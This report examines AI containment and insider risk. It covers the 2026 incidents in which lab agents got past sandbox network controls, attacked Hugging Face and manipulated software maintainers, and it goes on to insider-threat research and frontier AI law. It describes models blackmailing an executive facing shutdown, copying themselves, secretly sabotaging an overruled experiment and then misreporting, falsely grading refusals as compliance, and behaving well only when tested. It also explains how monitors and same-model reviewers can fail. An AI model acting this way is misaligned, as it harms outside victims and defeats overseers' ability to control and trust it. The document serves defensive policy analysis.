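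The philosopher David Chalmers had already pointed out in *The Singularity* (2010) that a perfectly sealed AI would be useless, because nobody could observe anything it did. Later researchers therefore looked for a channel narrow enough to be safe but still useful. In *Leakproofing the Singularity* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy explicitly addressed Lampson's problem and suggested strict limits on the questions people could ask and the form of the replies.

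Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke described two designs in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). In the first, the AI can only choose from a short list of answers. Ten yes-or-no answers carry 10 bits, which allows 1,024 possible messages and leaves little room for a persuasive speech. A cap of one gigabyte a day would do a lot to protect a large model's weights, but it lets through 800 million times as many bits.

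The second design rewards the AI only for answers that nobody reads, so its training gives it no incentive to influence readers. These answers are chosen at random, and an automatic system scores them once the outcome is known. This works for predictions that a machine can check, such as next month's price of wheat, but it is hard to see how it could work for writing software.

A different reply was that people wouldn't keep AIs in boxes anyway. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that can act would be more useful than ones that only advise, so competition would favour them. His argument has held up well. Labs now sell agents that run commands and browse the web, and the business depends on agents being able to do this.

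The debate also concerned a guard who knows that the AI is dangerous and has agreed to keep it contained. The volunteers and strangers whom Mythos 5 tried to manipulate in AISI's exercise had never agreed to guard anything and didn't know they were dealing with an AI under test. A lab can't stop its staff from reading a model's answers, but it can stop the model from writing to everyone else, which would have protected the people in that exercise.

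### What organisations changed in 2026

During its response in July, OpenAI isolated its research sandboxes almost completely. It blocked all outgoing connections and later removed the package service from the sandboxes. Its permanent rules are less strict. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through any other system, which is nearly Lampson's rule. The one exception is a service that provides stored copies of online material for specific tasks. Other research may use this service to fetch live pages, but only with case-by-case approval.

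Two separate layers of network controls now surround high-risk work, one at the sandbox and one at the wider cluster of machines. OpenAI wants agents to have few, if any, ways out even if they take over a whole cluster. It is also adding controls to stop agents, or services they have compromised, from changing their own network boundaries.

The exception may be a weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI had a similar service for controlled web access, and on 26 May agents used it to write to Hugging Face accounts and set up their relay there. Fetching a page requires sending a request, so seemingly read-only access can still have effects. The new rules are much stricter, but they still depend on a shared service doing only what OpenAI intends.

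Anthropic began limiting access in early April. It set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, retired some shared internal services and reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Anthropic says this work did not cover evaluations, especially those run by other companies.

In August, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new practices. By default, a hacking test should have no internet access, and its only outside connection should be to the model. The key for that connection should stay outside the sandbox, where the agent can't take it. Testers should verify this setup before every evaluation, and have the model look for ways out under close supervision before the real test. Prompts should tell the model not to use the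 internet, instead of telling it that there is none. Anthropic follows the same practices.

Anthropic went further in October, when it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those unrelated to hacking. The suspension is to last until the company can guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). Сизов reports in *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (2026) that the company also conceded its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer.

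Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports four kinds of behaviour, one of which resembles a problem Lampson described. Claude had a limited tool for fetching web pages and got round the limits by using an outside service that the tool could reach. Suspending live access in evaluations completely prevents this behaviour there, but it would not have prevented the paywall case, which arose in ordinary internal work.

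The UK institute, AISI, used to provide internet access in its hacking exercises by default, but staff must now actively justify it. AISI is also building finer network controls into these exercises, as it had already done for all its other evaluations. It had considered open access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it didn't revisit the decision quickly enough as models improved. It now holds that good containment should work even if a model tests the boundaries.

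### What the limits cost

AISI had good reason to leave internet access on. A human attacker can look things up and download tools, so a model that can't do so may appear less dangerous than it is. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against the risks.

AISI's Zero Energy test revealed great hacking ability without giving the model internet access, which suggests that evaluators can isolate a model and still learn much about what it can do. But the simulated network took months to build, and much of the work of isolating a model is making a convincing imitation of what it can no longer reach.

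The immediate disruption was considerable. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). They were still on hold later that month, when OpenAI published an account acknowledging significant costs and delays to its research. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped work on most new features for a time, in a security effort that mostly came before the incidents. After the incidents, it also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

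Most of those burdens occur once, but the inconvenience continues daily. Suppose a lab runs 10,000 agents a day and 2% of them need a website that isn't on the approved list. If a person spends five minutes on each request, that takes nearly 17 hours of staff time a day. The lab will be tempted to approve requests automatically or keep adding sites to the list, and either would gradually restore the reach the lab had removed.

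Taking away access can also make agents try harder to get past the remaining barriers. The agent with the spreadsheet task in May probed OpenAI's package service because it couldn't open the online files it needed. OpenAI found that such probing was especially common in training when tools or internet access were missing or broken. A lab that disconnects its agents therefore has to check that they can still do their tasks, or at least give them an acceptable way to stop. Anthropic's practices require testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution, and AISI has added similar checks.

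Isolation is still useful, because an agent with an impossible task has to get past a barrier before it can attack strangers. With an open connection, it can start at once. But the barrier's strength matters more when thousands of agents have a reason to test it.

### Defences at the receiving end

The organisations that an agent contacts can also limit its reach. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, and PyPI's automatic security systems removed it within about an hour. This happened before Anthropic knew that its model had published anything, and it didn't depend on PyPI knowing that the publisher was an AI.

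The package was removed after an hour, but 15 systems had already run it. Fast removal limits how far bad code spreads, but it doesn't protect the first machines that run it. The damage could have been much worse if the package had been one that ordinary programmers use. Its name came from instructions inside the fictional exercise, so few real people would have had a reason to install it.

Checks that companies introduced against spam and fraud also helped. Requiring a phone number delayed Mythos 5 but did not stop it, because one email provider was less strict than the others. An identity check therefore protects only as well as the least strict service a model could use instead.

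In AISI's exercise, the last defence was the caution of a maintainer and a stranger. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on vigilance. Many maintainers work unpaid in their spare time. A project can carefully examine one suspicious proposal a year, but if it receives fifty a week, it will probably accept a bad one eventually, especially if false identities vouch for it.

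AISI's advice to outside organisations is mostly conventional. It recommends getting the basics of security right and being careful when verifying code from strangers. Sites that host public files could also search those files for exposed passwords and cancel any they find. The Hugging Face credentials that agents found in a public dataset would not have worked if somebody had revoked them first.

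Defences outside the lab, such as a package registry's checks, still apply if a model's weights are stolen. The lab's network controls don't restrict a stolen copy running elsewhere, but that copy still has to get a malicious package past the same registry to publish it.

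## What do cases of human insiders teach?

Employers faced a version of this problem long before AI agents existed. Some jobs require access to secrets or important machines, and anyone in such a job can misuse that access. Least privilege reduces the number of people who can do so, but some people still have to read intelligence reports and maintain networks. Researchers have for decades studied people who abused this kind of trust, and some security specialists now want to apply the same methods to AI models.

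### Who counts as an insider

Under a policy adopted in November 2012, the US government defines an insider as any person with authorised access to a government resource, such as staff, buildings, information or networks. An insider threat is the danger that this person will use the access, "wittingly or unwittingly, to do harm to the security of the United States". The National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Program Foundational Documents* reprints the policy, along with the 2011 presidential order that created the task force. The policy came with 26 minimum standards, including monitoring of activity on classified networks. According to the task force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), these standards are still mandatory for every executive agency that has access to classified information.

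The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which advises American companies as well as the government, uses a wider definition. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes people who used to have access and people who simply know a lot about the organisation. It covers employees who ignore security updates, send a document to the wrong address or help an outside criminal. It lists sabotage, espionage and violence as harms, as well as theft.

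Both definitions depend on access and harm, so an insider doesn't have to take anything or intend any damage. An engineer who sells a model's weights is an insider threat, and so is one who accidentally deletes the only backup.

The Federation of American Scientists criticized this breadth in *Insider Threat Policy Equates Leakers, Spies, Terrorists*, pointing out that the 2012 policy puts very different people in a single category. The 2011 order does exempt disclosures that whistleblower laws protect. A broad category makes sense for deciding whom to watch but is less useful for deciding how to respond to an incident, because recovering from a leak is very different from regaining control of a machine.

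### Four insiders

Edward Snowden was a contractor for the National Security Agency. In 2013, he copied a huge number of classified documents, flew to Hong Kong and gave many of them to journalists. The US government charged him with espionage and cancelled his passport, but it couldn't get the documents back.

Ana Montes, the Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba, spied for the Cuban government from the mid-1980s until her arrest in September 2001. She memorised what she read at work, typed it up at home and passed it to her Cuban contacts. Because she carried no documents out of the office, a search of her bag would have found nothing.

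Terry Childs was the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic network. In July 2008, he refused to give his superiors the passwords. The network kept running, but the city could not administer it for 12 days, until Childs, who was in jail, gave the mayor the passwords. A jury convicted him in 2010.

Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official, sold secrets to Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in February 2001. The FBI knew that somebody was betraying its sources, but it spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer. It identified Hanssen only after buying a file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

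| Insider | What left the organisation | What stopping the insider could achieve | Closest AI threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snowden | Copies of documents, in bulk | Little, once others had copies | Exfiltration |
| Montes | Remembered facts, a few at a time | An end to the messages | Action through a channel |
| Childs | Nothing | Little, until he gave up the passwords | Misuse of permitted access |
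| Hanssen | Documents and secrets, over two decades | An end to the deliveries | Action through a channel, with repeated theft |

The comparison with Snowden understates the danger of stolen weights, because a thief can put a stolen model to work, whereas a document can't do anything by itself. The comparison with Montes shows that a limit on data volume can't protect secrets small enough to memorize. If she remembered 500 words every working day, at six bytes a word, she would have taken 12 megabytes over 16 years of 250 working days. A trillion-weight model is about 83,000 times as large, so nobody could steal one this way. But a person could easily remember a password or the main idea behind a new training method.

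### What larger studies found

Famous spies are unusual, so ordinary cases are a better guide to what most employers face. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents of sabotage by insiders in important American industries and public services between 1996 and 2002. Researchers from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, worked backwards from the damage in each case, using court records, investigators' reports and interviews.

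| Finding | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The attacker had already left the organisation | 59% |
| The attacker worked entirely by remote access | 56% |
| The attacker worked partly by remote access | 8% |
| The attacker had authorised access at the time | 43% |
| The employer had failed to disable the attacker's access | 26% |
| The employer had disabled it, but the attacker got in anyway | 31% |
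| Revenge was at least part of the motive | 84% |

Most of these insiders were therefore outsiders by the time they attacked. Many used a colleague's password or an account they had secretly created, much as OpenAI's agents used a stolen key. In one case, a defence manufacturer dismissed the administrator who had built its network. Code he had left behind then deleted the only remaining copy of the software that ran its factory. The company put the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people.

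The sample is limited to cases found in news reports, court databases and Secret Service files, and companies often keep such incidents quiet. Keeney and colleagues also left out insiders who mainly wanted money or information, so the study can't show whether sabotage is more common than theft. The study is also more than 20 years old, and remote work has since become much more common, which has probably made attacks from outside the building easier.

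Later CERT research on theft found a different pattern. Moore, McIntire and colleagues analyzed 48 cases in which insiders stole confidential information in *Justification of a Pattern for Detecting Intellectual Property Theft by Departing Insiders* (2013). More than half of the insiders took at least some of it within 30 days of leaving. Moore and colleagues estimated that an employer could catch about 70% of such thieves by reviewing only their last two months of activity.

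That estimate assumes that reviewers can tell theft from ordinary work, a question the study left for later. It also assumes that the main harm comes after the insider leaves, so catching the theft any time before then is soon enough. The second assumption fails for weights, because a thief with suitable hardware could have a copy running within hours.

Across the two studies, thieves tend to act before they leave their jobs, when the employer can still inspect their computers, while saboteurs often come back over the network afterwards. An employer that checks only what people take with them will miss many of the saboteurs. CERT has since collected more than 3,000 incidents of all kinds. Its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) includes separate practices for preventing data theft, controlling remote access and closing the accounts of people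 who leave.

### The argument for treating AI models as insiders

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, set out the argument in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a 2026 memorandum written with the AI Policy Network. The two organisations reduce insider risk to two elements, authorised access and harmful action, and find both in AI models.

The evidence that AI models have access to sensitive systems is strong. By 2026, the Pentagon was running AI models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service had more than 1.3 million users. Staff could use the service to build agents that handled some of the Pentagon's most sensitive unclassified data. For evidence that models take harmful action, the memorandum relies mostly on experiments in which models leaked information, sabotaged work or tried to copy themselves. It acknowledges that behaviour in such tests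 doesn't necessarily carry over to real use. But it notes that a model can cause a leak by mistake, which the official definitions already count as insider risk.

Most of those definitions refer to "a person" or to "personnel", so programmes built on them may not cover AI models at all. The memorandum recommends three measures:

- testing each model under hostile conditions that match its intended use;
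- monitoring it continuously and blocking harmful actions promptly;
- adding safeguards that still work if the model gets past the tests and the monitoring.

It also wants agencies to decide in advance which behaviour would cost a model its access.

Martin and Mercer (2025) argued in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* that the basic principles of personnel security would apply to AI insiders too, and urged personnel security specialists to work with AI researchers. Official advice has been slower to change. CISA updated its insider threat guide for employers on 9 September 2026, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reports that the new AI material covers only the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) notes that this leaves out the risk from AI systems with their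 own access.

The memorandum is convincing about the gap, but it overstates the similarity when it calls the risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. Although the harm to the victim may be the same, the two risks have to be prevented differently, because safeguards against people depend on facts about them, such as that they fear prison and can be in only one place at a time.

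### Experiments with AI insiders

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether AI models would act as insider threats, in *Agentic Misalignment: How LLMs could be insider threats*. Researchers gave 16 models from several developers access to email at fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. In other scenarios, models passed confidential files to a competitor, and many took an action that would have let an executive die. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to protect themselves or their goals.

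Anthropic has since reported much better results on the blackmail test. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for other kinds of misconduct. An AI auditor played the people and systems around each model, usually 20 times per scenario, and another AI classified the results. In a separate experiment, models graded records of another model's behaviour, giving 90 answers each.

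| Fictional situation | Misconduct counted | Results |
|---|---|---|
| A research agent objects to an experiment at an AI lab | Secretly undermining the experiment | Gemini 3.1 Pro 11 of 20; Kimi K2.6 1 of 20; ten other models 0 of 200 |
| A founder hides a payment to himself while closing a company | Altering the company's records | DeepSeek V4 20 of 20; GPT-5.5 13 of 20; Opus 4.8 1 of 20; Sonnet 4.6 0 of 20 |
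| A model grades another model that refused an instruction | Recording the refusal as compliance | Mythos Preview 86%; Opus 4.8 74%; GPT-5.5 11% |
| A lab publishes a misleading safety result | Sending confidential information outside | Opus 4.7 3 of 20; six models 1 of 20; six models 0 of 20 |

In the clearest case of sabotage, Gemini objected to an experiment, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini then made the training run ineffective and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted what it had done only when the leader asked direct questions. Nothing left the fictional lab, and Gemini used only the access its job gave it. Many other models interfered with the same experiment but told the team. This is still disobedience, but a lab can correct it far more easily.

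The last scenario shows why blocking a model's own connections may not be enough, since the model could still act through a person. In an earlier version, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors but couldn't. It then gave a worried employee evidence, told her how the information could get out and helped her word a message, which she posted to researchers at other labs. She had contacted the model several times, and it warned her about the risk to her career. The concern was legitimate, so this case is harder to judge than the sabotage.

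Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce failures and refined them on particular models, so the percentages can't be used to rank models fairly or predict how often they misbehave at work. The experiments are better evidence of what models may do when their aims conflict with their instructions. In at least one similar case outside the laboratory, an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a public software project, to pressure him into changing his mind.

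### Vetting a model

Governments vet people by looking into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, and sometimes by giving them a polygraph. This vetting has a mixed record. Montes passed a polygraph in 1994, nine years into her work for Cuba. An employer also can't put a candidate through the same temptation a thousand times to see how often they give in.

A lab can test a model thousands of times. If the model behaves well in 3,000 independent tests, the lab can be about 95% confident that it would misbehave less than once in 1,000 tries under the same conditions (3 ÷ 3,000). No background check on a person provides a comparable estimate. But at a rate just under that limit, a model that performs 100,000 tasks a day could misbehave almost 100 times a day.

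The phrase "under the same conditions" also raises a serious difficulty, because a model may behave differently when it thinks it is being tested. In the 2025 blackmail experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. Lynch and colleagues mention a later experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but did so in about 7% of runs when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test. People also behave better when they know someone is assessing them, but a human employee can't keep that up for 20 years without mostly doing the job properly. A model might face a test one minute and real work the next, and behave well only in the test.

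A lab also has to vet a model's instructions and scaffold along with its weights, since they strongly affect what the model does. A model that passes its tests as a chatbot might not pass them as an agent with a password. A lab should run new tests before giving a model new access, much as a clerk who moves to a more sensitive post needs a higher clearance.

### Two keys and one model

Banks and armies often divide a dangerous task so that nobody can complete it alone. Separation of duties gives different steps to different people, and a two-person rule requires two people to approve the same step. Keeney and colleagues recommended both for system administrators, so that an angry administrator could not release harmful code without help.

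Two-person rules work because two people rarely go wrong in the same way at the same time. Suppose one employee in 100 would approve a harmful change. If the second reviewer's judgement is independent, both will approve it one time in 10,000. If the reviewers are instead two copies of the same model and always agree, the figure stays at one in 100.

The grading experiment suggests that this is a real danger. Lynch and colleagues showed models 18 records in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction for ethical reasons, such as an order to help with mass surveillance. The models had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, which it plainly had not. When the researchers said that the honest answer would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 86% of the time. When they said that the wrong answer would have this effect, the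 rate fell to 17%. Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to protect values it shared with the model it was grading.

Using a model from another company as the reviewer might help, since GPT-5.5 was wrong only 11% of the time. But the researchers had chosen refusals that Claude models were likely to sympathise with, so the comparison favours other companies' models. AISI's replays of the attack on the software maintainers found similar failures in models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. For the most important steps, such as access to weights or changes to a successor's training, the second approval should come from a person who has time to examine the request.

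Human organisations also get a lot of unplanned protection against insiders. In the 2005 study, people outside the security staff detected 71% of the incidents, and in nearly a third of cases someone else knew something about the insider's plans or activities. Most of those who knew were co-workers. A lab that replaces a team with copies of one model loses colleagues who might have become suspicious. None of the agents that attacked Hugging Face alerted a human.

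### Can a lab deter a model?

Punishment may deter fewer human insiders than employers hope. Ninety per cent of the saboteurs in the 2005 study faced criminal charges, but 85% had not considered how severe the consequences could be. This evidence is one-sided, though, because the study covered only people who attacked their employers and so left out anyone deterred by the fear of prison.

A lab can't deter a model with the threat of prison, and it has little else to threaten beyond retraining or deletion. If the model tends to avoid these outcomes, the threat could give it a motive to resist instead of behaving better. The blackmail scenario began with a plan to shut the model down, and OpenAI's o1 sometimes tried to copy itself after reading that it would be replaced.

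Another part of the advice on human insiders applies better to AI models. Most saboteurs had a grievance about work, so Keeney and colleagues suggested formal ways for employees to raise complaints. Lynch and colleagues similarly let the graders decline to answer. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong answers then fell from 86% to about 4%, although Sonnet 4.6 still answered wrongly 27% of the time. Giving a model an acceptable way to refuse takes little effort, and nobody has to settle whether the model has real grievances first.

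### Watching and stopping

Human insiders give warning signs, but employers see only some of them. Eighty per cent of the saboteurs had already worried somebody, for example by arguing with colleagues or missing work. System logs helped identify the attacker in 70% of cases, usually after the damage was done. A lab can record everything a model reads and writes, including much of its reasoning, without the objections that such surveillance of employees would raise.

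This advantage is smaller when an attack is fast. Reviewing someone's last two months of activity works when that person copies files before changing jobs, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face spread through its systems in less than a day. Reading a complete record on Monday would not have stopped an attack that took place over the weekend.

Stopping a model also leaves less risk behind than dismissing a person. A dismissed employee leaves with a grudge and knowledge of the systems, which is partly why so many of the saboteurs were former staff. A model that has stopped running can't hold a grudge or try old passwords. Another run of the same weights may behave the same way, but it starts without the first run's memories, though it may find notes or passwords left behind.

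Even so, stopping an insider doesn't always restore control. Childs was in jail for about a week before San Francisco regained control of its network, because only he knew the passwords. A lab that lets an agent run an important system should make sure that people also have working credentials, or switching off the agent could lock them out of the system.

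## Do company rules and laws cover both kinds of threat?

Rules for AI models often apply only when a particular event occurs, such as theft of the weights, release of the model, the start of internal use, or harm to somebody. A model could attack an outside company from inside a lab without being stolen or released, and a rule that depends on theft or release would not cover the attack.

The main company frameworks and laws in 2026 are more specific about protecting weights than about limiting what a lab's own agents can reach. They do address internal use, but mostly by requiring labs to write plans and reports.

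### What the companies' frameworks require

Leading labs publish safety frameworks, which set out the abilities that would make a model dangerous and what the company would do in response. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve of them. One common element is security that keeps unauthorised people away from the weights. Another is a set of measures against unauthorised use of a model's dangerous abilities. An approved agent that misuses an open connection fits neither well, because its weights are secure and its operators have authorised it to run.

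Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, three days before the Hugging Face intrusion began, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest version in December. It separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Earlier versions were stricter, and according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time. Anthropic changed its approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful lab paused alone, less careful ones might set the pace.

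Anthropic plans to keep its protections for model weights at least as strong as they are now. It recommends roughly RAND's level 4 for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or that could automate AI research. At its threshold for misaligned models with access to sensitive systems, it recommends some combination of internal restrictions, code review, monitoring and evidence of good behaviour. If its own models reach that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe their abilities, its monitoring and the remaining risk in its risk reports. The threshold concerns sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely, so breaking into one company to pass a test would probably not meet it.

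Older plans had a similar imbalance. In October 2024, Anthropic listed 17 kinds of security measure for its next level of protection, including fake weights to expose intruders. It also planned four layers of safeguards for deployed models, all aimed at misuse by customers. Some of the security measures, such as narrow permissions, would also restrict an agent, though that was not their main purpose.

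The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases its requirements on a model's abilities. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. Delaney and colleagues quote the framework's requirement that safeguards withstand malicious people inside or outside the company as well as "model misalignment risks". That requirement covers an agent's conduct in principle, but OpenAI still decides which connections the agent may have.

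| Framework | Security of weights | Agents' access to outside systems |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keeps current protections; recommends about level 4 for the most dangerous models | No fixed limit; recommends monitoring or restricting models internally |
| OpenAI | Security controls from the "High" level | No fixed limit; safeguards must account for misalignment |
| Google DeepMind | Recommends levels from 2+ to 4, depending on ability | No fixed limit; suggests measures for high-stakes internal use |

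OpenAI and Anthropic adopted specific limits on network access in 2026, but announced them in their responses to incidents rather than in their frameworks. California and New York require large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the state can enforce a network restriction if a company includes it in its framework.

### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 (Anthropic, *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, 2025). Most of the law's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

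*California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's copy of the enacted law, includes duties relevant to both kinds of threat. A company's framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. But the law sets no minimum standard for these plans, as Delaney and colleagues point out, so a company can comply by following a weak one.

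The law also requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a model. Deploying means making the model available to a third party, unless this is mainly for development or evaluation. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack, so it would not have needed to publish a report for that model.

This gap matters more when labs delay releases. On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models. A pause postpones the public report but doesn't by itself stop a lab from using a model internally. During that time, California would depend mainly on the confidential summaries that large developers must send its Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These cover any assessment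 of catastrophic risk from internal use.

New York's RAISE Act is nearly identical and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the original in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's amended text, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The largest labs would barely notice a fine of that size, though they might care more about the publicity.

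Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Audits could be particularly useful for checking agents' access, because an auditor with enough access can test whether a sandbox described as isolated in a written plan actually is.

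### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to fine them since August 2026. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which has a chapter on safety and security.

The Code is unusually explicit that AI models can themselves be insider threats. It requires signatories to guard against "(self-)exfiltration or sabotage carried out by models", as quoted by Delaney and colleagues. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model, including to develop, oversee or test other models. However, the Act doesn't specify whether it covers purely internal use. The Code defines "use" to include use by the developer, which supports a broad reading, but it's unclear whether the Act covers a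 model that a company never puts on the market.

| Rule | If weights are stolen | On release | For internal use | If harm occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Incident report if the theft leads to death or injury | Public transparency report | Plan, and regular confidential summaries | Report on deaths, injuries or catastrophic damage in specified cases |
| EU Code | Incident report for a serious breach | Report to the AI Office | Some duties, but uncertain scope | Report on several kinds of serious harm |

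Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a risk analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The Hugging Face case lasted about 17 days, so an analysis with the same 30-day deadline could have been published after the case was over.

### Would OpenAI have had to report the Hugging Face intrusion?

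SB 53 was already in force in July 2026, and New York's amended law uses the same four-part definition of a "critical safety incident". The table shows how that definition applies to the intrusion, assuming the models were large enough to fall under both laws.

| What counts as a critical safety incident | Does the intrusion qualify? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights, or their alteration or theft, "that results in death or bodily injury" | No, since there were no known injuries |
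| "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Almost certainly not |
| "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | No, for the same reason as the first case |
| A model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring | Possibly, but two further conditions apply |

The agents' conduct resembles part of the laws' definition of catastrophic risk, which includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models evading their developers' control. But a risk meets that definition only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Nothing OpenAI or Hugging Face has published suggests harm on that scale. New York's law also doesn't count a fall in a company's share value as property damage.

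The best argument for requiring a report is the agents' deception. They faked results and tried to fool the scorer, though they seldom tried to hide from people. They also got past OpenAI's network controls by exploiting a software flaw, which is not necessarily deception.

To be reportable, the deception must occur outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive OpenAI, so this exception probably wouldn't apply. The behaviour must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A regulator could point to the hundreds of agents that joined the attack, while OpenAI could answer that the agents were trying to pass a test and caused limited damage. The state laws probably would not have required a report, although a cautious company might have filed one. The result would be the same in Illinois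 if its law uses the same definition.

European rules probably cover both kinds of threat. The AI Act defines a serious incident as an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to certain harms, including death, serious damage to property and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code's reporting schedule also covers a "serious cybersecurity breach" involving a model, such as theft of weights or a cyberattack. Administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's server clusters looks serious enough to qualify. OpenAI might have disputed whether the Code covered its unreleased research model, but the breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

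OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its models were probably responsible. If that counts as the discovery, any report would have been due on these dates:

| Rule | Normal deadline | Due date | Report required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE | 72 hours | 23 July | Probably not |
| EU Code | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach | 25 July | Probably |
| SB 53 | 15 days | 4 August | Probably not |

The Code allows between two and 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. Both state laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

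OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, ahead of all three dates. A deadline that starts at discovery wouldn't have shortened the long period before OpenAI knew what its models had done. An earlier starting point might have helped. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious activity inside OpenAI to the test. If that activity had counted as an incident, New York's deadline would have been 30 June, 11 days before the intrusion, and California's would have been 12 July, a day after the intrusion began.

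Even a report filed promptly might not have reached Hugging Face, because the state laws let officials pass reports to other parts of government but don't require them to warn a victim.

The state definition also covers stolen weights poorly. If a foreign intelligence agency copied a frontier model and no one had yet been injured, the theft would not count as a critical safety incident. By the time the copy caused enough harm to qualify, the developer might be unable to stop it. The Code handles both threats better because it makes a serious breach reportable even if no one has been hurt.

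### Proposals to govern internal use

Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) helped establish internal deployment as a separate policy problem. It defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. Such a system may have weaker safeguards than a public product and more access to company resources, and its users may include other AI systems.

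Apollo Research reviewed more than twenty existing and proposed legal texts and found that some could already cover internal use if courts read "deploy" broadly. California later chose a narrow definition of the word and wrote separate provisions for internal use. Apollo Research also recommended five measures for companies:

- testing for deceptive behaviour before internal use, with controls to match;
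- rules on which people and AI systems may use an internal model, and for what;
- a technical team to monitor internal use and a board to oversee decisions about it;
- sharing safety information with selected staff and government agencies;
- emergency plans prepared with governments.

The rules on use come closest to limiting an agent's reach, because they could specify who may start it and which systems it may contact.

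The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research organisation, put more emphasis on national security. Its paper *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, by Acharya and Delaney, covers theft by foreign states as well as hidden copies, self-exfiltration and sabotage of later models. Acharya and Delaney thought the industry's security was probably inadequate against the strongest attackers. They wanted the US government to test more internal systems and share intelligence about threats with companies. Intelligence about foreign hackers would do more to protect weights than to restrain a lab's own agents, whereas government testing could help with both.

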